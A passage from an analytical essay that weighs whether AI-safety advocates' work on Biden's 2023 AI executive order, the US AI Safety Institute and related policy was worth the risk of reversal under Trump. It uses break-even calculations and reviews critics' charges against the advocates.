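| 0.3 | 71% | 43% |
| 0.6 | none: worth doing even if reversal is certain | 75% |

With residual value (r) at 0.3, the odds of reversal affect whether the work was worth doing only if backlash (B) is between about 2.7 and 4.2. With B at 3, for example, the work is worth doing at 36 per cent, the central estimate for the day of the signing, but not at 47.5 per cent three months later. Below that range, the work is worth doing at any odds that were defensible in October 2023, and above it, at none of them. Most of the dispute should therefore be about backlash and residual value, which people have discussed much less than whether Trump's return was foreseeable.

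The strategists could also influence both r and B, while they had almost no influence over who won the election. A grantee who publishes her testing methods, or trains staff who would stay on under another President, raises r. One who finds Republican co-sponsors probably lowers B. She may also lower p, because a partisan label both hurts later efforts and makes reversal more likely, so the terms are less independent than they look in the formula.

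The order didn't have a single residual share either, since finished guidelines would outlast a revocation and the companies' reporting duty mostly would not. If r was 0.1 for the reporting duty, its break-even probability was 56 per cent with a backlash cost of 1 and 33 per cent with a cost of 3. For someone worried mainly about catastrophe, the reporting duty is a much closer call than the order as a whole.

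The formula also leaves out the chance of not winning the order. Someone deciding in January 2024 whether to build on the order could ignore that chance, because Biden had already signed it. In July 2023 there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance of an order with reporting duties, so a strategist had to multiply the first two terms by 0.8. With a 36 per cent chance of reversal, that lowers the value before backlash from 7.5 to 6.0. A loss of just 2 from backlash would then have made the alternative as good.

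### Accepting many failures

Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, had argued publicly in 2016 for what it called hits-based giving, in which a few enormous successes make up for a large number of failures. It was open to funding work with a more than 90 per cent chance of failing if the expected value was high enough. One illustration compared a \$1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with another of the same size that had a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. Open Philanthropy would consider the two equally promising, because each prevents 500 deaths on average.

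By that standard, a 47.5 per cent chance of reversal was not alarming. A funder who accepts these principles can't object after January 2025 that the order was risky, though she could still object that the potential benefit was too small for the risk, or that failure did harm beyond the loss of the grant.

Suppose a policy has a 90 per cent chance of reversal, with B = 1 and A = 4. If nothing survives a reversal, the policy has to be worth more than 50 to justify the work. If 30 per cent of its value survives, it only has to be worth more than about 13.5. Even a modest surviving share therefore makes the work much easier to justify for a funder who expects to lose most of the time. The American conservative legal movement, which Open Philanthropy cited as a success, seems to have worked partly like this. Its donors funded long-term, high-risk goals without being able to predict success, and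 eventually changed how the legal profession works.

The case for hits-based giving relies on an analogy with venture capital, which is weak in one respect when applied to policy work. An investor in a failed company usually loses only her stake, but a failed campaign can create new opponents who will also oppose groups that had no part in it. Because other people bear much of the harm from backlash, a funder who counts only her own losses will underestimate B.

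Open Philanthropy had partly allowed for this. The 2016 essay recommends weighing the best plausible case against the worst, including the damage a misguided project could do. It also says the funder would not go out of its way to avoid controversy, since big successes often involve changing social norms or the minds of powerful people. Both points are reasonable, but they don't establish how much controversy is too much.

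The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has since become more explicit. Its *Hits-Based Giving*, in a version written after the revocation, warns that a badly run advocacy campaign "might set back a policy goal" and that the funder's estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. It also reports that the funder's biosecurity team paid for advocacy on pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, and that most of the proposed government funding never came despite early momentum. Choices made in 2023 can't be faulted on the basis of wording written later, but the pandemic case may count against them to the extent that its disappointing results were already visible, because it was also a policy window that had looked promising at first.

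Even a funder who is right to accept failures needs some skill at choosing which risks to take. The essay acknowledges possible survivorship bias in its examples, since nobody knows how many projects failed for each success. A later post, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, called the approach plausible but proposed studying how often it had worked. The approach also needs many bets that do not all fail together, which was hard to arrange among federal AI policies that depended on the same election.

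### Which policies were worth having

V is the hardest of the five to estimate, as people in the field admitted. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* was an attempt to estimate it better. Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises large donors. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people it thought knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 (47 per cent) replied. They said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce the risk from AI" but broader than a single project. They also gave their overall plan for getting through the development of very powerful AI, and their estimates of when such AI would arrive and of the risk of existential catastrophe.

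The survey is good evidence that the funder knew how little it understood and tried to find out more before the turn to policy, but weaker evidence about whether the bets were good. Rethink Priorities put the findings in a separate folder with conditions on sharing, so the public announcement describes only the questions. The announced questions cover which goals were worth having and how soon AI would become dangerous, but not how long a policy would last after a change of President or what would be lost if an attempt failed.

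The survey also became outdated almost immediately, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, just after the answers came in. One of the people who ran the survey later wrote in a comment under *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* that ChatGPT and what followed had opened policy windows, so new readers might notice odd omissions. A funder in June 2023 therefore had a recent survey of expert opinion, but it predated the opportunity she was deciding about.

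A policy could also succeed and do harm. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* calls this "sign uncertainty", because nobody can be sure whether the value of achieving a goal is positive or negative. The funder often declined to prioritise a goal for this reason. Suppose a policy is worth 10 if it helps and −10 if it harms, with a 10 per cent chance of harm. V then averages 8 instead of 10. With r and A as before, the break-even probability falls from 71 to 54 per cent if B is 1, and from 43 to 18 per cent if B is 3.

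In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, published twelve policy ideas for the United States, including tracking advanced chips, licensing the most capable models, and requiring tests and independent audits. He tentatively favoured all twelve, but he thought none had received enough scrutiny and warned that any of them could do net harm, even if he was right about the dangers of AI. The economist Tyler Cowen replied that one proposal, for security features on chips, would hurt the reputation of effective altruism, the movement that much of the field's money came from. So by the spring of 2023 a prominent person in the field had publicly acknowledged doubts about V, and a critic had told him about B.

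### Would regulation have come anyway?

A policy can be very valuable even if advocating for it adds little. The formula should include only the difference the advocates made, and in late 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett gave a reason to think this difference was smaller than they supposed.

In many stories about AI risk, society hardly reacts until it is too late. Barnett thought that Biden's order, the Bletchley summit, the extinction statement and the hearings in Congress had made this look wrong. They all happened while AI still had little effect on the economy, and their timing suggested that the new language models had caused most of this reaction, rather than a special push by campaigners. He expected governments to tighten the rules as AI became more powerful. He gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that by 2035 the United States would have regulations with sensible requirements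 for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

He still supported policy work, but he wanted people to put less effort into making regulation happen and more into making it good, because governments often respond to a new technology with hasty rules. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass copy protection even in some cases where the copying was lawful. He was especially doubtful about broad public campaigns.

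If Barnett was right, the case for the work in this example weakens more than it would under most plausible changes to the odds of reversal. If a quarter of the order's value would have come without the strategists, V is 7.5 instead of 10. With a backlash cost of 1, the break-even probability then falls to about 48 per cent, almost exactly the estimated chance of reversal in January 2024. If half the value would have come anyway, V is 5 and the break-even probability is zero, so the work would have been no better than the alternative even if the order had been certain to last.

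People who disagreed replied that these policies had taken a great deal of effort, much of it from people in AI safety, who would have to keep working as opponents of regulation organised. One sceptic also wanted historical evidence of how often bursts of political talk had led to real action. Barnett's prediction did rest on a short run of events, mostly from a single year. But the people crediting advocates were often advocates themselves or their friends, so their word alone does not establish that advocacy worked.

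Comparisons with other governments give Barnett some support on the quantity of regulation. China regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, although worries about human extinction had much less influence there. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before those worries were widespread. The comparisons support him less on the content of regulation. In 2022 the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding document concerned largely with discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated decisions. Without people worried about catastrophe, Biden's order might have looked more like the *Blueprint*. A drafter who had no contact with them seems very unlikely to have listed evading human control through deception as one of three dangerous abilities.

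Judging by the evidence available in late 2023, some executive order on AI was probably coming anyway, and advocates probably had more influence on what section 4 said than on whether there was an order. A funder should therefore have heavily discounted the value of general campaigns for regulation, but applied a smaller discount to the work of people who could explain to officials which abilities to test for. Barnett recommended something close to this, and his critics could accept it too, since many of them already worked on the details of policy.

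If governments tend to regulate more as AI improves, as Barnett argues, a revocation is likely to be temporary, and a later government may reuse the old text. This raises r but lowers V. Someone in 2023 who was optimistic about regulation therefore had less reason to work for the order, but also less reason to fear its revocation.

### MIRI's comparison

After about two decades of work on the technical problem of aligning AI with human interests, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research (MIRI, 2024). It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to.

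MIRI gave no numerical odds of success. It called such efforts "very unlikely to save us" and said that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. Because this argument compares policy with the alternatives, it can justify policy work at almost any odds. If, for illustration, policy has a 2 per cent chance of preventing catastrophe and the best technical plan has a 1 per cent chance, policy remains slightly ahead even if reversal destroys 47.5 per cent of its successes and leaves nothing behind, since it still has a 1.05 per cent chance. MIRI said that its plan would probably fail when it announced the plan, so it can't be faulted for not knowing this.

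MIRI had a low opinion of A because of its own record. By December 2020, its leaders thought that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that MIRI had since become more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. The hope came from how people had responded in 2023. At a Senate forum that MIRI's chief executive attended, Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to a doomsday scenario. MIRI had not predicted that level of interest at the start of the year.

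Others put A higher. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She agreed that a policy push could help in the short term, but thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term. She also expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. A commenter argued that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that most of them shared similar assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence about whether the problem was solvable. If that is right, another researcher with new ideas could be very valuable. Another participant, who defended MIRI's choice, admitted that he would be much less keen on government intervention if he thought researchers would solve alignment in time.

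MIRI's choice was consistent with its beliefs, but those beliefs were unusually pessimistic. A funder who thought technical research was going well could not use MIRI's reasoning to justify the same choice. The revocation of Biden's order is poor evidence about MIRI's strategy, because the order's reporting requirements for American companies fell far short of an international halt.

MIRI expected the policy work to have some value even if policymakers weren't ready to stop large training runs. It thought 2023 and 2024 might be a good time to set precedents and lay groundwork in case a serious AI accident alarmed them later. It did not say how much of this would survive a hostile President. But a strategist who accepted the argument would have judged the work partly by what officials could resume after a setback, and less by whether a particular order stayed in force.

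### Acting early or waiting

A strategist in 2023 could also have waited. A few years later, the dangers might be clearer, voters might care more, and experts might know which rules help. Waiting would lower the risk of supporting a bad policy and might make a good one harder to reverse, but dangerous AI could arrive before the rules were in place.

The balance between these depends on when someone expects such AI. In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do most of what people can. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one person answering 52. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a median of 9 years implies a 32 per cent chance of arrival within five years, while a median of 30 years implies 11 per cent.

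Suppose a funder could hold her money for five years and then get 8 units of value from it, more than she could expect in 2024 because the danger would be clearer, but would get nothing if dangerous AI arrived first. The chance that it has not arrived by then is 0.68 with a nine-year median and 0.89 with a thirty-year median, so waiting is worth about 5.4 or 7.1 units. At the January 2024 odds of reversal, acting at once is worth 5.7 if backlash subtracts 1 unit. A funder with the nine-year median should then act, though only just, and one with the thirty-year median should wait. If backlash subtracts 3 units, acting at once is worth 3.7 and both should wait.

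These figures leave out the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive without being dangerous straight away, which favours waiting. They also leave out the possibility that Congress will be less willing to listen in five years than it was in the summer of 2023, which favours acting early. A disaster could renew its interest, but officials in a hurry tend to use whatever draft is at hand. When congressional staff asked Akash Wasil for a draft in 2023, he had none to offer. Drafting early would have taken few resources and would not have required anyone to win a vote.

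Short timelines also made it important that the order last. By the median estimate of MIRI's researchers, artificial general intelligence had only about a 9 per cent chance of arriving during the fifteen months the order was in force. Even people who expected it unusually soon therefore had to assume that most of the order's value would come after January 2025. Strategists who defended the order as an urgent response to AI had particular reason to consider who would be President then.

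Acting early doesn't require restricting AI early. Muehlhauser wrote in April 2023 that being able to slow AI during the most dangerous period, which he expected to come later, mattered more than slowing it immediately. MIRI's off switch follows the same logic, although MIRI would have preferred a halt. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues for avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's capacity to act. The essay came too late to guide anyone in 2023, but Muehlhauser's list shows that the idea was already available.

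Much of Executive Order 14110 fits this approach, because its reporting duty gave officials information but no power to stop a training run. Given what was known in October 2023, the timing argument therefore supports the reporting duty better than it supports a six-month pause. Officials would learn something even if AI progressed slowly, and the duty cost companies little compared with a ban. How much backlash it caused is a separate question, since opponents may react to what they expect a reporting rule to lead to.

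### The same people, or only the same money?

Critics who think the effort should have gone elsewhere usually say that policy work took people away from technical research. But the number of people doing technical safety research roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. It might have grown faster without the turn to policy, but nobody knows by how much.

Many of the policy jobs also needed people with different skills from alignment researchers. A good congressional aide has to know how a committee works and whom to call, and most alignment researchers don't. A commenter on MIRI's announcement asked whether staff hired for technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could switch to policy and outreach, which might need different skills. Moving those who couldn't would have wasted their research ability without producing much policy. For people who already wrote papers on AI governance,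 as most of the field did according to Wasil, the best alternative to another paper may have been a meeting with an official rather than a career in machine learning.

Policy and technical research did compete for people where policy needed technical expertise. A government institute that tests advanced models has to hire people who understand them, and AI companies and safety research groups want the same people. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI before founding a research non-profit, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. The job took him away from research, but testing models is itself technical work, and what he learned there could be useful to researchers. It would therefore be wrong to count his whole salary or his whole year as a loss to the technical side. Thiergart similarly wanted MIRI's researchers to work on safety standards,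 which would have served both policy and research.

Money is easier to move between policy and technical work than people are. A dollar for a policy fellowship can instead pay for a researcher's computing time, if there are good researchers left to fund. Open Philanthropy supplied more than half of the AI safety funding counted for 2024, so its choices between the two kinds of work mattered more than anyone else's. But if it had already funded every technical project it thought worthwhile, its policy spending took little money away from technical research. We would need its grant memos to tell how far that was true in 2023.

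So the calculation should use a different A for each person. With V and r as before and a backlash cost of 3, a lawyer with no technical training, whose best alternative is worth 1, has a break-even probability of losing the order of 86 per cent. She should therefore have gone to Washington at any odds that people could defend before the election. For an excellent alignment researcher whose alternative is worth 6, the break-even probability is 14 per cent. Even with a backlash cost of 1, it is only 43 per cent, and the chance of losing the order was higher than that by January 2024.

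## Mistakes that could have been seen at the time

People can do worthwhile work badly, and critics have accused the strategists of several avoidable mistakes. An alleged mistake counts here as a strategic error only if it meets three conditions:

- The warning was available before the election of 5 November 2024.
- A better option was open.
- Taking the warning seriously would have changed the choice.

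Election day is only the outer limit, because a warning also has to come before the choice it concerns.

Anyone who searches the record for warnings should also look for forecasts that pointed the other way. In July 2024, for example, Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* suggested that Trump would have "a much harder time repealing" the order if agencies had completed most of its tasks. That was plausible for the guidelines agencies had finished, but wrong about repealing the order.

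### An order from one party

Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington that wrote model legislation on AI safety. In the comments under his post *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), he called it "careless to push for an EO that's only supported by one party". He argued that an executive order is never bipartisan, so advocates should first have found Republicans willing to endorse the proposals in public.

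He also thought the order was worth little by itself. A company could report that its model seemed risky and then release it anyway, so real protection depended on later laws. He believed going around Congress had made those laws harder to pass. In the break-even formula, his view implies a low value for the order and a high harm from backlash.

A commenter defended the executive order, arguing that many people had expected Congress to do nothing significant soon, which made executive action attractive to anyone who thought time was short. The commenter added that the order had drawn attention to safety evaluations at AI companies and made it more respectable to talk about regulating training as well as deployment, and that a company that must report bad test results has a strong reason to get better ones, even without further rules.

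Opponents of the order shared this view of Congress. On the day of the signing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wrote in the institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage* that comprehensive AI legislation looked unlikely in the near term. By July 2024 he was saying that the order had "derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action" and that the White House should have worked with Congress first (R Street Institute, *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*). Both statements could be true, since a bill can gain momentum and still be unlikely to pass. But a strategist who trusted his forecast in October 2023 would have had no reason to wait for Congress.

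Green-Lowe says that the field ignored his advice to insist on co-sponsors from both parties, but the words he quotes come from his own post of May 2025, six months after the election. He may have given the advice privately before then. In the titles of its press statements, which are listed from December 2023, the Center for AI Policy never criticised the order before the election as the work of one party, though the statements themselves may have. In its *Statement on the 2024 State of the Union* (2024), published on 7 March, Green-Lowe said that AI safety "isn't just Congress's job" and urged the White House to take three steps immediately, including stronger cybersecurity standards for federal grants. His organisation welcomed bills with sponsors from both parties, but it doesn't seem to have said publicly that the order was a mistake.

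The earliest clear warning came on 8 November 2023, nine days after Biden signed the order, when GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) predicted that it "could politicize the somewhat bipartisan AI waters in Congress" and relieve some of the pressure on Congress to act. The warning takes up part of one sentence. The commentary then discusses six other problems under their own headings, from a shortage of experts to review by the courts, so a careful reader could easily have come away worried about hiring rather than partisanship.

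The objections were harder to miss by March 2024, when a House subcommittee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI". Thierer told the subcommittee that the order was no substitute for a law. Chilson complained to the House that month that the order burdened software development without authorisation from Congress (*Chilson Testimony*, 2024).

Voters were less divided than politicians. Defense One (2024) reports that in Ipsos polling from the autumn of 2023, over 70 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of the order's initiatives, such as developing tests to make sure that AI systems are safe. But only 39 per cent of Republicans supported its plans to admit more highly skilled immigrants, and its measures on AI in criminal justice and healthcare were also less popular with them. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute found that 75 per cent of each party preferred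 a careful approach over racing to build extremely powerful AI, according to TIME. The institute supported AI safety legislation, so the wording of its poll deserves some suspicion.

Given these polls, advocates could have asked the White House to put the tests for weapons risks into a separate, shorter order, away from immigration and civil rights. Critics rarely mention this option. Republicans might have had less reason to attack such an order, though they might still have opposed it because it was Biden's. But the White House decided what went into the order, and Biden had allies who wanted the other parts.

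The charge therefore fails against people who supported the order before Biden signed it. No public warning about partisanship seems to predate the signing, and the main alternative was a federal law with perhaps a 5 per cent chance of passing. The charge is stronger against anyone who read the commentary of 8 November and then did nothing to recruit Republicans. Even those readers had only 24 days before Trump promised to cancel the order, so recruiting Republicans might have reduced the backlash without saving the order. By April 2024 a Republican senator was backing the AI Safety Institute, so the remaining criticism is that recruiting Republicans took a few months too long.

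### Writing the institute into law

People called for legislation from the day President Biden signed his executive order on AI, 30 October 2023. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and so was in a position to act, praised the order that day and said that Congress must now "set a permanent framework" (Vote Smart, *Cantwell Applauds President Biden's Executive Order on AI*, 2023). Representative Yvette Clarke wanted Congress to "codify these safeguards into law" (Axios, *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work*, 2023). In January 2024, Turner Lee and Malamud warned in *How Congress can secure Biden’s AI legacy* that without action by Congress the administration's AI policies might be temporary, "subject to the whims of the next president".

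On 18 April 2024, Cantwell and Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute (AISI) a statutory basis and directed it to write voluntary standards and guidelines. Five days later, more than 80 organisations, including the Center for AI Safety, sent Congress a joint letter asking for full funding for the AI work of NIST, the institute's parent agency (Federation of American Scientists, 2024).

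Cantwell's committee pulled the bill from a session planned for May, as DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* notes, and took it up again on 31 July. Two days before the July session, more than 45 organisations asked Congress to authorise the institute. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Green-Lowe's group. Two more Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, had joined the sponsors by then, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*.

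The committee approved the bill by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted. Senator Blackburn's office put her name first in its announcement, *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill*. Ted Cruz was still hostile, saying the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute" (MeriTalk), although Cantwell had told him that none of the legislation before them included Biden's order (Communications Daily).

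The committee accepted several of Cruz's amendments. One required the President to stop agencies from saying that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way", as Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances* reports. Civil rights groups had good reason to dislike that, but for someone who cared mainly about engineered pandemics, it was a small concession in exchange for a permanent institute.

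After the vote, the main obstacle was lack of time. On 14 August, Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) called passage before the end of that Congress unlikely because of the August recess and the election. The firm thought Chuck Schumer probably meant to attach AI provisions to a bill that Congress had to pass at the end of the year. The annual defence bill was an obvious candidate. A House committee approved its own version of the AI legislation on 11 September, again by voice vote (Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&amp;T Committee* (2024)).

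The best-known letter followed on 22 October, two weeks before the election. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, more than 60 companies, non-profits and universities asked Congress to authorise the institute before the end of the year. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this an "easy, bipartisan step". Twelve organisations sent Congress another letter on 22 November (Center for AI Policy's *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End*, 2024). Cantwell formally sent the Senate bill to the full chamber on 18 December, four and a half months after her committee had approved it (The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*). The Congress ended on 3 January 2025 without a vote on the bill.

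Congress often passes minor provisions in large bills in December, so the October letter was not absurdly late, but the campaign as a whole started late. Green-Lowe estimates that even a bill with passionate support from both parties needs at least six to nine months. Six to nine months from 18 April is mid-October to mid-January, which left hardly any room for a cancelled committee session. Once Republicans had won the election, they could wait and write their own bill.

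An advocate who took the danger seriously would have put the statute ahead of the funding request. The warnings dated from October 2023, Republican sponsors were available, and drafting a bill takes few resources. The advocates could fairly reply that in January 2024 the institute was two months old and had done little that Congress could codify, that nobody outside the Senate controls a committee's calendar, and that somebody must have worked on the bill for a while before April.

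The likely benefit was small. Suppose that starting in January would have raised the chance of a statute from 20 to 30 per cent. Suppose also that the institute had a 75 per cent chance of lasting until 2028 without a statute and a 95 per cent chance with one. The earlier start would have added

(0.30 − 0.20) × (0.95 − 0.75) = 0.02

or two percentage points to the institute's chance of survival. For someone who thought Trump would certainly close it if he won, which at even election odds meant a 50 per cent chance without a statute, the gain was 4.5 points. These inputs are guesses, but the sums would have to be badly wrong to make the delay a disaster. The bill would not have saved the companies' reporting duty either, since its standards were voluntary.

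Leaving the institute without a statute for so long meets all three conditions. It was a strategic error, and probably a minor one.

### Leicht's case against regulating early

Another charge is that safety advocates pushed too hard for binding rules on dangers that did not yet exist. Anton Leicht (2024), a doctoral researcher who also worked for the AI policy think tank KIRA, made the fullest version of this argument in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, published on 3 December. He was writing four weeks after the election and two months after the veto of SB 1047, so he already knew about most of the losses he was explaining.

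Leicht thought that the policy window that opened after ChatGPT had been too small for the advocates' ambitions. The Californian bill had left behind an organised opposition, the EU had used up a lot of goodwill on its AI Act, and France seemed intent on obstructing safety efforts. Only Britain looked like an exception. He doubted that the campaigns had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely. They had made more people aware of the risks, but he expected medium-sized accidents to do that anyway.

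He thought part of the trouble was that advocates had to describe frightening possibilities to justify strict rules. They usually hedged with care, but the hedges got lost in short meetings and press reports. His example was AI that helps someone design a pathogen, which made the risk vivid and left some decision-makers thinking it was more urgent than the evidence supported. When later evidence suggested that current models posed only a limited biological risk, advocates who had relied on the example lost credibility. He feared that officials would then discount better-founded warnings.

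Rules against future dangers are also politically difficult. Companies face the paperwork immediately, but the benefit is avoiding a disaster years later, so few voters notice any improvement in their lives.

Leicht also complained about the allies and enemies that safety advocates had made. In Brussels, advocates wanted rules for general-purpose models, but to save those rules they had to help rescue the whole AI Act, including provisions that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which let critics portray the bill's supporters as people protecting their jobs from AI. Advocates also drew accusations of regulatory capture when their testing proposals matched what the leading AI companies wanted. Many of SB 1047's critics kept fighting after its author had made real concessions, and Leicht expected them to be quicker next time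 because they now knew each other and which arguments worked.

Leicht thought advocates should have used the first policy window to secure funding and legal protection for government institutes that test AI. The institutes had met little resistance when governments founded them and had since built up expertise, and their advice would carry weight once the dangers were more concrete. The American institute was politically vulnerable mainly because the administration had tied it to a contentious order.

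He assumes that risks grow fairly smoothly, so that smaller accidents warn governments and give them another chance to act. He concedes that his argument is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous in sudden jumps. He also says that advocates who believed 2023 was their only chance may have made the opposite mistake by not going "more all in".

Green-Lowe answered him the following May. He accepted that the failure of a mild bill in liberal California could make officials elsewhere think the case for safety rules was weak, but he saw no better course. Advocates who talked about catastrophe for years without proposing a law would look insincere, and if they kept quiet, people would later ask why they had hidden the danger. He also thought they couldn't get a bill past the industry unnoticed, and that a bill would only reveal opposition that was already there. By his count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet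 and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, most of whom would have had jobs without any AI safety campaign.

That rebuts the idea that advocates could have avoided opposition by waiting, but not Leicht's claim that losing a fight makes the other side better organised. The 299 lobbyists already had employers, but the academics and start-up founders who fought SB 1047 had no standing organisation until they came together to oppose the bill.

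A version of the warning existed in 2023. On the day of the order, Thierer complained that worst-case scenarios from "dystopian science fiction" were driving the AI debate. Matthew Barnett argued the same year that governments would regulate anyway, and too hastily. Strategists had some reason to discount Thierer, because he opposed most regulation regardless of timing. The alternative was also available, since Britain and the United States both founded institutes in November 2023.

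Whether the warning should have changed someone's plans depends on what they believed about sudden jumps, and nobody could settle that question in 2023. Someone who expected the danger to rise gradually should probably have moved effort from SB 1047 to the institutes, but someone with MIRI's views had no reason to. The narrower complaint about pathogens is easier to accept, since advocates can describe a risk accurately whatever they believe about how AI develops. But Leicht names no meeting or document, so it is hard to say who exaggerated.

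### Warnings of a backlash

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, held a debate on whether to campaign for a pause in AI development. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023), one of three posts that opened the debate on 16 September, argued against a pause. People now cite its title as a warning of political backlash.

Her main argument, however, was about what a pause would do. She thought campaigners were unlikely ever to get a global pause that did what they wanted, and that enforcing one would require governments to have such strong powers that the risk of a permanent world tyranny would become unacceptable. She also expected alignment research to enter a "winter", because researchers would have no new models on which to test their theories, and plausible errors would become accepted doctrine. No pause happened, so the events of 2025 neither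 confirm nor refute her argument.

The political warning came five weeks later, on 23 October, a week before Biden signed the order. *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (Clare, 2023) begins with people who oppose new housing near their homes. They present themselves as friends of affordable housing or of local birds, which few people can argue with. The comparison suggests that campaigners who want to slow AI would do better to demand conditions that each sound reasonable than to demand a halt.

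In 2024 Trevor Levin made a similar criticism. He helped Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, decide which AI governance work to support, but he was writing in a personal capacity. He thought that some people in AI safety policy relied too heavily on the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people take seriously at a given time. In this model, a radical demand widens the window and makes moderate demands look tame. Levin pointed out that a radical demand can also make its supporters and their allies look unreasonable, and that busy officials judge proposals quickly, by whether the people behind them seem credible. He thought the most effective groups in Washington pursued small wins that were good in themselves and left less to ask for next time.

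He admitted that he knew of little systematic evidence either way and asked readers for studies. His post therefore gave good reason to look into the question, but too little evidence to be sure of the answer.

The order's reception offers mixed evidence. Thierer connected the order with talk of doom, and he named licensing and new regulatory agencies among the demands that such fears had produced. But the opposition did not need a pause campaign to start. Americans for Prosperity's *President Biden’s Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration’s Hostility* (2023) attacked the order the day it was signed for expanding government oversight and copying Europe, objections the group could have made to almost any federal rule. In December 2023 the investor Ben Horowitz objected to regulating "math, FLOPs and R&D", which TIME reads as a reference to the order's computing thresholds. He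 said his firm would support candidates who agreed with it and oppose those who did not. He said this more than two years before the industry's election spending of 2026, so a strategist at the start of 2024 already knew that rich opponents planned to enter elections over a rule that only required reports.

Levin advised pursuing small wins, and a reporting duty and a testing institute are about as small as federal policy on catastrophic risk gets. His warning would have changed nothing for the people who worked on those. It applies to anyone who campaigned publicly for a pause after October 2023 while hoping for moderate laws in the meantime. Campaigners who thought only a halt would prevent extinction had heard the objection and rejected it, because they considered the small wins nearly worthless. The open letter of March 2023 came before any of these warnings, including Tyler Cowen's in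 April.

### Asking for too little

Other critics at the time thought the strategists were too timid. On 18 September 2023, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, agreed in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* that the world needed governments to agree to pause large training runs, and that it could not delay. In a 12 October post listed in *AI Pause Debate*, Greg Colbourn called a global stop to frontier AI development "our only reasonable hope".

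The warning came early enough, but no better option was available. Even the six-month pause requested in March had not happened, and the governments at Bletchley promised far less than a halt. Asking for a halt might have prepared people to accept one later, but this is the Overton window argument again, and it has the same lack of evidence. Someone who was sure that nothing less than a halt would work could reasonably have asked for one anyway, but for everyone else, a demand that no government would meet was hardly better than a modest gain.

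The strategists could also have had more people asking for the same things. Green-Lowe estimates that in 2025 American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and he thinks the field should have begun "massive lobbying efforts a few years ago". He ran an advocacy group that needed money, so he was not neutral. But Akash Wasil had pointed to the same shortage in late 2023, in his account of his meetings in Congress. Levin, who was cautious about radical demands, also thought people in the field badly underrated the importance of the US government.

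Advocates are hard to hire. Green-Lowe needed all of 2024 to build a team of ten, partly because he could not promise experienced people with mortgages that the funding would last. He thought longer grants and professional recruiters would help, and a funder could have paid for both in 2023.

Even with more lobbyists, regulation would still have depended on the next President. On Green-Lowe's optimistic schedule, a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support would take 29 months to produce working regulations, until October 2027. A bill introduced with the same support in June 2023 would have produced them in about November 2025, so Trump's officials would have written much of the regulation.

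### The charges side by side

| Charge | Earliest dated warning found | Available alternative | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backing an order without Republican sponsors | 8 November 2023, GW Regulatory Studies Center | Recruit Republicans to endorse safety testing while the order was in force | No error before the signing; possibly a minor one in the months after it |
| Leaving AISI without a statute | 30 October 2023, Cantwell and Clarke | Start the campaign for a bill by January 2024 | Strategic error, probably minor |
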